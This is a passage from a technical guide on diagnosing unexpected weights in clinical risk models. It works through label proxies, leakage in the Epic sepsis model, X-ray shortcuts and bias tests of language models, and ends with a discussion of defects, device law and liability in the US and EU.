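A respiratory nurse then explains that the training hospitals had a rule that an intensive-care team saw patients with chronic lung disease within hours of their arrival on the ward, but saw other patients early only if somebody asked. The ward score has no input for this early review. The vendor finds the reviews in the hospitals' records and divides the patients by whether they had one.

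| | Chronic lung disease | No chronic lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had an early review | 90% | 10% |
| Risk with an early review | 5% | 2.5% |
| Risk without one | 20% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 6.5% | 9.25% |

The overall risks are weighted averages:

- with lung disease: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- without lung disease: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25%

The odds are 0.0695 and 0.1019. Their ratio is 0.68, and its natural logarithm is −0.38, the coefficient in the model. Yet lung disease doubles the risk both among patients who had an early review and among those who did not. The negative coefficient therefore correctly describes the records as a whole, even though the clinicians who expected lung disease to raise the score were right that the disease increases risk.

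Two opposing effects produce the result. If the team had reviewed lung patients as rarely as everyone else, 18.5% of them would have deteriorated, 9.25 percentage points more than other patients. The extra reviews lowered the lung patients' rate by 12 points, to 2.75 points below that of other patients. With these risks, the coefficient's sign reverses only if the team reviews more than about 72% of lung patients. If the recorded review rate had been 50%, early review alone could not have explained the coefficient.

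When the vendor refits the model with early review as an extra input, the coefficient for lung disease becomes positive, between 0.72 and 0.81. After the fever example, the investigator should want more evidence than one successful adjustment, especially as the team may have reached the healthier patients first. The explanation also implies that about 20% of lung patients and 10% of similar patients without lung disease deteriorated in the year before the hospitals introduced early reviews. If the records from that year show no such difference, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

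If the records do show this, the low scores for lung patients are accurate only where the early reviews continue. If a hospital began using the score to decide whom the team should see, lung patients would lose their priority. If their review rate fell to 10%, the same as for other patients, 185 of every 1,000 would deteriorate instead of 65.

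## Wrong labels, leaked answers and shortcuts

Two clinicians checked the vendor's training rows for Puzzle B and confirmed that the vendor had recorded each outcome correctly, but they did not ask whether it was the right outcome to predict. A model can fit accurate records closely and still rely on a criterion nobody intended, because the label measures the wrong thing, an input reveals the answer, or some feature of the data source happens to correlate with the disease.

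| Problem | Warning sign | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy label: a recorded quantity stands in for the outcome of interest | Two groups of patients have the same scores, but one group is sicker | Compare the scores with several measures of illness in each group |
| Leakage: the inputs contain information that comes too late or gives the answer away | Accuracy is surprisingly high, and orders or treatments have large weights | Score patients only at times before clinicians acted, and retrain without the inputs that clinicians' actions produce |
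| Shortcut: a signal predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the disease | Accuracy is almost perfect on the original data and much lower elsewhere | Test within each data source, at a new site, and with the signal altered |

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*, examined one widely used product. They had the scores, medical records and costs of patients at a large hospital, so they could compare Black and White patients with the same score.

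At the score above which the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Their blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes and kidney disease were also worse. But at each score, the two groups cost about the same. The software was predicting how much a patient would cost, as its makers had trained it to do. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

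A simple model shows how this produces the disparity. Suppose spending per unit of illness is 20% lower in one group of patients than in another. If a patient from each group has the same predicted cost, the one from the group with less spending is 25% sicker (1/0.8 = 1.25). This can happen even if the software doesn't use race as an input, and the product did not use it.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the label had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they also tried a label that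 combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

A cost label can distort the weights of medical inputs too. An illness that is expensive to treat gets a large weight even if it is rarely dangerous, and missed appointments may get a negative weight because patients cost less when they don't attend. Testing on held-out patients won't reveal the problem if the test also uses cost as the outcome.

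The investigator therefore needs other measures of illness, preferably ones with different weaknesses. A count of diagnoses misses illnesses that no doctor has looked for, so it may understate illness in people with poor access to care. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but not every patient has had them. Deaths are reliably recorded but too rare to show differences in milder illness. If all of these measures show that one group is sicker than another at the same score, the label is the likely cause.

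The invented ward score needs this check too. Suppose its label is death or transfer to intensive care. A transfer depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed, and some wards can treat a deteriorating lung patient with a ventilation mask without moving them. The label would then miss some lung patients who deteriorated, which could explain their negative weight in Puzzle B.

To find out, the vendor adds the start of mask ventilation to the label. This counts 12 more patients with lung disease and 25 more without it as deteriorating, which raises the rate from 6.5% to 6.9% in the first group and from 9.25% to 9.4% in the second. The coefficient moves only from −0.38 to −0.34, so the label accounts for a small part of the negative weight, and early review remains the better explanation.

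### When a doctor's order gives the answer away

Leakage can make an uninformative model look good. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that clinicians ordered blood cultures for 72% of hospital patients with sepsis. Suppose they also ordered them for 10% of other patients, and that a "model" simply reports whether there has been an order. If a yes-or-no input is present in a proportion s of patients with the disease and f of those without it, then

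ranking accuracy = ½ + (s − f)/2

where ranking accuracy is the chance that a patient with the disease scores higher than one without it, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.81, which many hospitals would consider good. Before anyone orders a culture, however, every patient has the same score and the accuracy is 0.50.

The timing error in the sepsis treatment research was another form of leakage, but it came from a mistake in preparing the data. Here the prediction comes too late to be useful, even though the order's recorded time and the code may both be correct.

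### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's first sepsis model had about 50 inputs, including medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early*. Its training label was a proxy for sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and its inputs included some of their orders.

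In 2021, researchers at Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the American government's. Its ranking accuracy before the onset of sepsis was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases (67%), according to NHLBI, the American government's heart, lung and blood institute, although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model found, and clinicians missed, only 7% of the patients with sepsis, a figure more relevant to leakage.

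This study could not establish why the model did poorly, because its patients and its definition of sepsis both differed from those in Epic's analysis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently.

Kamran and colleagues then tested for leakage directly. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and identified when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They used each patient's highest score before a cutoff time, and moved that cutoff earlier.

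| Scores included | Ranking accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than chance. The middle row is not a fair test of early warning, because in 85% of sepsis cases a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Accuracy fell most, to 0.53, with only the scores from before the blood culture order, compared with 0.61 for the scores from before the order for fluids. Doctors often order cultures because they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect the largest fall there.

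Part of the fall has causes other than leakage. Less information is available about a patient early in a stay, and a shorter period gives a patient with sepsis fewer chances to reach a high score. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its accuracy fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps three-fifths of the fall in Epic's model would have happened without leakage. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

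Before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the comparison model was only 0.02 less accurate than Epic's, so Epic's extra inputs added little at that stage. An investigator with access to the training data can test the effect of such inputs more cleanly by retraining the same kind of model without orders, treatments and counts of tests. If accuracy measured over the whole stay falls a lot, but accuracy before clinicians act hardly falls, those inputs were mostly leaking the answer.

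University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a timing problem in which information that is very useful for identifying sepsis can reach the record too late to help. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic replied that other hospitals had found benefits, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% figure comes from a before-and-after study that used billing codes to find its sepsis patients, and Dutta and colleagues consider it highly vulnerable to bias.

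The evidence on antibiotics is better. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Ohio, compared emergency patients whose clinicians saw the alerts with patients who had usual care. Patients whose clinicians saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A model with leakage can still help if its alert makes staff act faster on a suspicion they already have, but a hospital shouldn't expect it to find patients the staff have missed.

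### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it (STAT, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*). The new version was meant to depend less on antibiotic orders, but Dutta and colleagues still list administered drugs among its inputs.

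Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, repeated the test on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They treated the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment clinicians recognised sepsis.

| Health system | Ranking accuracy before sepsis | Ranking accuracy before clinicians recognised it | Median warning before recognition |
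|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only the cases the model flagged correctly. The first version did worse at all four sites, with accuracies of 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis. Leakage therefore seems a much smaller problem in the second version, though false alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, before a blood count is available.

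Staff could see the new model's alerts during this study, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy, but sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, they found that accuracy did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, ranking accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while a measure of how many flagged patients had sepsis improved from 0.24 to 0.38. These opposite changes suggest that leaving out the later scores also changed the mix of patients, so leakage may not be the only cause of the fall.

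Knowledge of the future can also leak into the evaluation. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays in Massachusetts. One analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The ranking accuracy was 0.86, but clinicians can't know in advance which eight hours to look at. When the researchers instead checked the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average accuracy was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

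Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual predictions over eight hours and obtained 0.84. Their model was trained locally and they combined the predictions differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. A hospital comparing published figures should check how the researchers chose the scores before concluding that one model is better than another.

### Clinicians' decisions inside the label

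The label can still depend on clinicians' orders after those orders are removed from the inputs. In Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore recorded as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the evaluation counts a correct alert as a false alarm. Scoring patients earlier cannot correct this, so the investigator has to ask clinicians to read a sample of records, including those of patients with high scores and no cultures.

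The label can also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues found median warning times of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that onset, so some alerts might arrive after a careful clinician would have started treatment. However, a doctor on a busy ward often can't give a case the full attention that someone reading a written account can.

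### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 how badly this could mislead. Their models had a ranking accuracy of about 0.99 on held-out images from the original collections, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. When the researchers altered some of these features, the models' predictions changed, which was stronger evidence than the maps.

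The formula for a yes-or-no input shows how a model can look accurate without detecting any disease. Suppose hospitals X and Y each supply 1,000 images, with 900 from infected patients at X and 100 at Y. A model that recognises only the hospital has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so its ranking accuracy is 0.90 on the combined images but 0.50 on the images from either hospital alone.

An investigator can run this check on existing data by calculating accuracy separately for each hospital, scanner or ward. The check is impossible when all the infected patients come from one collection and all the uninfected ones from another, as in many early COVID-19 datasets. A model trained on such data may have learned to identify the collection instead of the disease.

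For a risk score, the equivalent test is to refit the model separately on each training hospital's data. An input with a large weight in the combined data but almost none within any hospital is probably a proxy for the hospital. In Puzzle B, the vendor finds that the coefficient for lung disease is negative in every training hospital, so this kind of shortcut does not explain the negative coefficient.

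### A new site, matched patients and altered signals

Testing at a new site can expose a shortcut because the accidental connection may not exist there. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to predict in such patients. The new site may also define the outcome differently or have a fault in its data feed, so a replay test should come first.

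Good results at a new site don't rule out a shortcut either. If the old and new hospitals both use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, for example, a model that recognises the machine would do well at both. The best new site is one where the suspected connection is absent or reversed, such as a hospital that uses portable machines for every patient.

Where no such hospital exists, the investigator can instead match each patient who has the disease with one who does not but who had an X-ray on the same machine, in the same month and at a similar age. If the model separates patients well in the full data but poorly within the pairs, some of its accuracy came from the factors used for matching. Matching on age may also remove a real cause of disease, so the comparison is worth repeating with one factor at a time.

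Altering the signal is the most direct test. If a model relies on the lungs in an X-ray, covering the letters should make no difference, while covering the lungs should make the model useless. But a blank rectangle may change the prediction simply because it is unlike anything in the training images. To allow for this, the analyst covers an equally large area elsewhere in the image and compares the two changes. Swapping the letters between two X-rays is better because both images remain realistic.

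### Shortcut testing

A suspected shortcut such as age is harder to mask because its signs are spread across the whole image. A common alternative is to freeze the trained network and fit a small second model to predict the patient's age from the network's internal values. If the second model predicts age accurately, the network encodes age, but this does not prove that the network uses age to predict disease.

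Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, h₁ for fluid around the lungs and h₂ for age, and calculates its output as

log-odds = −2 + 1.5 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

Anyone who examines the internal values can read off the patient's age exactly, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the prediction. Even if h₂ had a nonzero weight, that weight might be justified, because many diseases are more common in older people.

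Brown and colleagues proposed a more informative method in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute and watch what happens to its predictions:

1. Give the network a second task, such as predicting age, that shares its internal values with the main task of predicting disease.
2. Train many copies. In some, training rewards the shared values for carrying information about age, and in others it penalises them for it. The strength of the reward or penalty varies from copy to copy.
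3. For each copy, measure how accurately the internal values reveal age, how well the copy predicts disease, and how much its errors differ between age groups.
4. Plot the differences between age groups against the strength of the encoding.

If the differences grow steadily as the encoding gets stronger, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. If they stay the same, the unfairness must have another source, such as poorer labels for one group. Brown and colleagues applied the method to X-rays and skin images and found cases where a shortcut did not cause the unfairness. In those cases, removing information about age would not have solved the problem and might have made the model less accurate.

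The method needs the training data and enough computing power to train dozens of networks, so a vendor can use it but a hospital that can only query the model cannot. Penalising the encoding of age may also damage other useful information in the network, so it's important to check accuracy and fairness together.

### Irrelevant details in a patient's message

Language models that give clinical advice receive free text, so almost anything about how a patient writes could influence the answer. In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues took patients' messages and changed details that should not affect treatment. They added spelling mistakes or extra spaces, made the writing more hesitant or more dramatic, and changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. The four models they tested became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem themselves. The changes also affected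 advice to women more than advice to men.

Also in 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases. They kept the medical facts the same and varied only personal details such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexuality. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of LGBT patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate.

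Companies have since replaced many of these language models, so the rates may not apply to the ones hospitals use now. But a hospital can run the same kind of test on its own system by sending each message twice, once in its original form and once with one detail changed, and counting how often the advice differs.

Language models can also give different answers to the same message, so the hospital has to send the original twice. If the advice differs in 4% of the identical pairs and 11% of the altered pairs, the change in wording accounts for about 7 percentage points. The direction of the changes also matters. If 80 answers change and the detail has no systematic effect, about 40 should become more cautious and about 40 less cautious, with a standard deviation of 4.5. It is very unlikely that 60 of them would switch from seeing a doctor to staying at home by chance.

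For each complaint, clinicians should decide which details are irrelevant before anyone sees the answers. A patient's sex should not affect advice about a cut finger, but it matters for abdominal pain because pregnancy is a possible cause. Even spelling mistakes may be relevant if a patient who normally writes clearly has suddenly become confused.

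## Deciding whether the behaviour is a defect

The cause of an odd weight shows where a repair would have to go, but whether the behaviour is a defect depends on the requirements, so somebody has to write those down first. For example, a rounding error that changes every risk in the sixth decimal place is a bug, but it doesn't change the numbers nurses see.

A useful requirement includes a tolerance, such as "The displayed risk is within half a percentage point of the formula's result". The rounding error passes this test, but Puzzle A fails it. Another example is "For patients with any common long-term illness, the average predicted risk is within two percentage points of the observed rate", which a hospital could use to test Puzzle B on its own patients.

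### Six questions in order

The questions with the clearest answers come first because the later ones depend on them. For example, debating whether a score should use kidney function is pointless while the system is reading creatinine in the wrong units.

1. Does the system compute what its makers specified?
2. Does the relation hold in new patients?
3. Does it still hold when the score itself changes who receives treatment?
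4. Does it serve the intended use?
5. Is it acceptable to use this input for this purpose?
6. What harm follows if the behaviour stays?

A replay test answers the first question for the live system, and rebuilding rows of the training table answers it for the model.

A hospital can test the relation in new patients by counting how many deteriorate. Suppose that hospital A has had 1,000 patients with chronic lung disease since it bought the ward score, and that their other inputs resemble those of the vendor's training patients. If the pattern holds there, about 65 will have deteriorated, and the count would fall between 50 and 80 in 95% of such groups. If lung patients at hospital A have the same risk as everyone else, about 93 will have deteriorated. If the hospital has no early-review rule and its team sees only 10% of lung patients early, the count will be about 185. A thousand patients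 are enough to distinguish the three cases.

Past records are less help with the third question, because the score was not yet guiding care when staff made them. A rough estimate can come from the figures in Puzzle B, where the intensive-care team did 4,400 early reviews among the vendor's 20,000 training patients, 2,700 of them for lung patients. Suppose the team can still do 4,400 reviews but starts with the patients who score highest. If patients are alike on the other four inputs, the formula ranks everyone without lung disease above everyone with it, so no lung patient gets a review.

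| Who gets the 4,400 early reviews | Lung patients who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lung patients, as now | 195 | 1,573 | 1,768 |
| Patients with the highest scores | 600 | 1,370 | 1,970 |
| Patients who benefit most | 150 | 1,595 | 1,745 |

Using the score to allocate reviews leads to 202 more deteriorations. An early review prevents 15 deteriorations per 100 lung patients but only 7.5 per 100 others, so using the score directs reviews to the patients who benefit least from them. On a real ward the other inputs would vary, so fewer lung patients would miss a review. The calculation also assumes that a review works equally well for patients who did not get one before.

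A model that stays accurate after a hospital starts using it may still be harming patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues explain why in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). If doctors withhold a treatment from patients for whom the model predicts a poor outcome, more of those patients do badly, and the prediction looks right. A hospital should therefore introduce the model ward by ward and compare patient outcomes, as well as checking its accuracy.

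To judge the intended use, the investigator checks whether staff use the system for the patients, at the time and for the decision described in the vendor's statement. A forecast that assumes patients receive current care is suitable for estimating how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow, because that estimate should include the benefit of early reviews, but it is wrong for identifying patients who would deteriorate without a review. A statement such as "supports clinical judgement" is too vague to test, so the hospital has to write down what staff do when the score is high.

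People may decide against using an input even if it is accurate and useful. One standard formula for estimating kidney function from creatinine multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black patients in the data behind it had better kidney function, on average, at the same creatinine level. A higher estimate could delay a patient's referral for a transplant. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. An analyst can work out how much accuracy a model loses without an input and which patients gain or lose, but the people accountable for care should decide whether to use it, preferably with patients among them.

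ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Its annexes split the probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises (P₁) and the chance that the situation then leads to harm (P₂). Suppose a hospital lets the ward score decide who gets an early review, and the share of lung patients who get one falls from 90% to 10%. Then P₁, the chance that a lung patient loses a review, is 0.8. P₂, the added chance of deteriorating without one, is 0.15. The product is 0.12, or 12 more deteriorations per 100 lung patients, and the severity is high because the outcome is intensive care or death.

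The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers have to set and apply their own criteria. A risk that exceeds those criteria is a failure to meet a requirement, so the size of the harm can determine whether the behaviour is a defect as well as how urgent it is. A small average risk may still justify action. The MHRA judged the overall risk from the QRISK2 errors to be low, but the tool was taken out of use as a precaution.

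### How the five explanations answer them

| Explanation | Computes what was specified? | Holds in new patients? | Holds when the score guides care? | Serves the intended use? | Acceptable input? | Harm if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading measurement | Score yes, chart no | No real pattern to test | No real pattern to test | Score yes, chart no | Judge the true weight | People act on a false reason |
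| Bug in deployment | No | Not in the live scores | No | No | Judge after the repair | Wrong scores wherever the fault occurs |
| Bug in the training data | Live system yes, training table no | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no | Judge after the repair | Wrong scores at every site |
| Learned pattern unfit for the use | Yes | Often yes | Often no | No | Sometimes no | Depends on the decision |
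| Sound pattern, mistaken expectation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, but a "repair" could cause some |

The data on new patients have to be collected independently of the training data, or they may contain the same error, as happened in the research on sepsis treatment.

Each explanation needs its own kind of proof.

| Explanation | Evidence that is enough | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading measurement | Changing the input directly does not move the score as the chart implies | The chart is a defect and the score is not |
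| Bug in deployment | A replay from source data gives a different score, and correcting one step removes the difference | Defect if the difference exceeds the tolerance |
| Bug in the training data | Rows rebuilt from the original records differ from the training table, and refitting on corrected rows changes the weight | Defect if the wrong weight breaks a requirement |
| Learned pattern unfit for the use | The records are right, but the pattern fails in new patients, under different care or for the actual decision | Defect for that use |
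| Sound pattern, mistaken expectation | Outcomes in new patients match the model, including where care differs | No defect |

Sometimes the investigator can't determine the cause, perhaps because the vendor has deleted its training data. The hospital can still decide whether the behaviour is a defect, because it can answer most of the questions by observing outcomes and how staff use the score. If lung patients deteriorate at three times the predicted rate, the score fails its requirement whatever the cause.

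If the hospital also can't tell whether the behaviour is a defect, it should choose the action that does least harm under every remaining explanation. Suppose nobody had recorded the early reviews in Puzzle B. Lung patients might really be safer, or something in their care might be protecting them. Keeping the score out of decisions about early review would do little harm if they really are safer, and could avoid up to 202 deteriorations among 20,000 patients if their care is protecting them. The hospital should then record "cause unknown", not "no fault found", and name somebody to look again by a set date.

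### When the clinicians were wrong

The clinicians' expectation can also be wrong. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and the tests rarely found anything. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients later had heart attacks or died.

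The model could have been wrong about the untested patients, since doctors may have seen something that wasn't in the records. The researchers therefore compared similar patients who arrived during different shifts, some of which had staff who ordered more tests. More testing reduced deaths, but only among patients the model rated as high-risk. The doctors seemed to give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain, and to judge risk too simply overall.

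An investigator should look for evidence of this kind before telling clinicians that their expectation was wrong. Accuracy on old records would not have been enough, because those records reflected the doctors' own choices about whom to test. Gennatas and colleagues had weaker evidence when they found that clinicians overestimated the risk for patients over 80. They compared the clinicians' ratings with recorded deaths, so they could not tell what would have happened under different care.

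### Is an unsafe learned pattern a bug?

Engineers disagree about whether to call a behaviour like Puzzle B a bug. Some judge a system against its written specification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues put a version of this view in the title of their 2019 paper on image classifiers, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that tiny changes to a picture often fool a classifier because it has learned real but fragile patterns in its data.

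The best argument for this view is practical. An engineer can find and correct a bug in the narrow sense. In Puzzle B, the code and records are correct, and retraining would give nearly the same coefficient, so searching for a bug would waste weeks. Two engineers will also usually agree on whether a system's output matches its specification, but they may argue for a long time over what a safe score should do.

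Others judge a system against the behaviour people need from it. Zhang, Harman and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Testing* (2020), define a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. By that definition, Puzzle B is a bug if the system is required to find the patients who need an early review.

The best argument for this view is that nobody specifies a trained model's weights, including the −0.38 coefficient. If "bug" means a departure from the specification, almost nothing a model learns can be a bug, and a vendor can protect itself by specifying very little. Patients also suffer the same harm whether engineers call the behaviour a bug or a learned pattern.

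The definition of "bug" matters most in contracts and statistics. If a contract requires the vendor to fix "bugs" free of charge within 30 days, the hospital would have to pay to fix Puzzle B under the narrow definition. The hospital can avoid this dispute if the contract instead covers "any failure to meet the requirements in this contract, whatever its cause". Published bug counts from two hospitals are also not comparable if the hospitals define "bug" differently.

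The narrow meaning of "bug" is more useful for an investigation because it separates searching the code from searching the data and the clinical care that produced it. The concern behind the broad meaning is just as important, but the word "defect" already covers it.

### Malfunction and defectiveness in law

US device law covers both views. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim on the device's labelling. A nearby definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, classes any deviation from a device's specifications or intended use as a "device failure".

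A vendor therefore cannot rule out a malfunction by showing that training worked as designed. The test is wider for a death or serious injury, where it is enough that the device may have been a factor, including through inadequate design, labelling or user error. But "as intended" refers to the use for which the maker labels or markets the device. If a vendor sells the ward score only for planning beds and a hospital uses it to allocate reviews, the vendor can argue that the score has not malfunctioned.

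In Europe, the main test for compensation comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), under which a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Software counts as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive still covers older ones. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the date as 9 December, which was the directive's original date until a correction in May 2026.

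A court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list bear on odd weights:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, which may be wider than the use the maker states;
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, such as a laboratory system;
- any ability to go on learning after sale;
- for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to do so.

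A better version of a model does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so a vendor can improve a model without admitting that the old one was unsafe.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier for complex products. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose required evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, which is much easier if it has kept its logs and training records.

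The maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence would be weak for Puzzle B, because researchers have known about the asthma pattern since the 1990s.

### Serious incidents in Europe

Regulators need to know about dangerous faults before anybody claims compensation. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 treats a malfunction, a decline in performance or inadequate information from the manufacturer as an incident. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health, so near misses can count.

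The EU's AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For AI that is already a medical device, the Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, so that manufacturers do not report the same injury twice. Manufacturers would therefore report a unit error like the one in Puzzle A only under device law, but a score that unlawfully discriminated against an ethnic group could require a report under the AI Act.

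The EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Which scores count as devices in America

American reporting duties apply only to medical devices, and some software that advises clinicians is not one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration draws the line. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from a statute. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all of them:

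1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

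The invented ward score is almost certainly a device, because it warns staff about an emergency. The FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, and considers people likely to rely more on automated advice under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis and software that uses hourly readings to warn of deterioration. The score might still meet the first criterion, because the FDA generally doesn't count routine vital signs taken at separate moments as a pattern, although it does count hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen.

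How far ahead a score predicts can change whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The guidance describes software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against this software, but would if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA would probably not enforce them against a calculator like QRISK2, which predicts risk over ten years. Software that predicts deaths 90 days and one year after a lung transplant is another acceptable example. The examples don't cover periods between 24 hours and 90 days, so a vendor with a 30-day score would have to ask the FDA.

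To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that software identify its inputs, describe how its makers developed and tested it, and alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. An alert about unexpected values would have exposed Puzzle A on the first day. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the equivalent disclosure requirements in the 2022 version seemed "virtually impossible to meet" because developers also wanted to protect trade secrets.

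### Who reports what, and to whom

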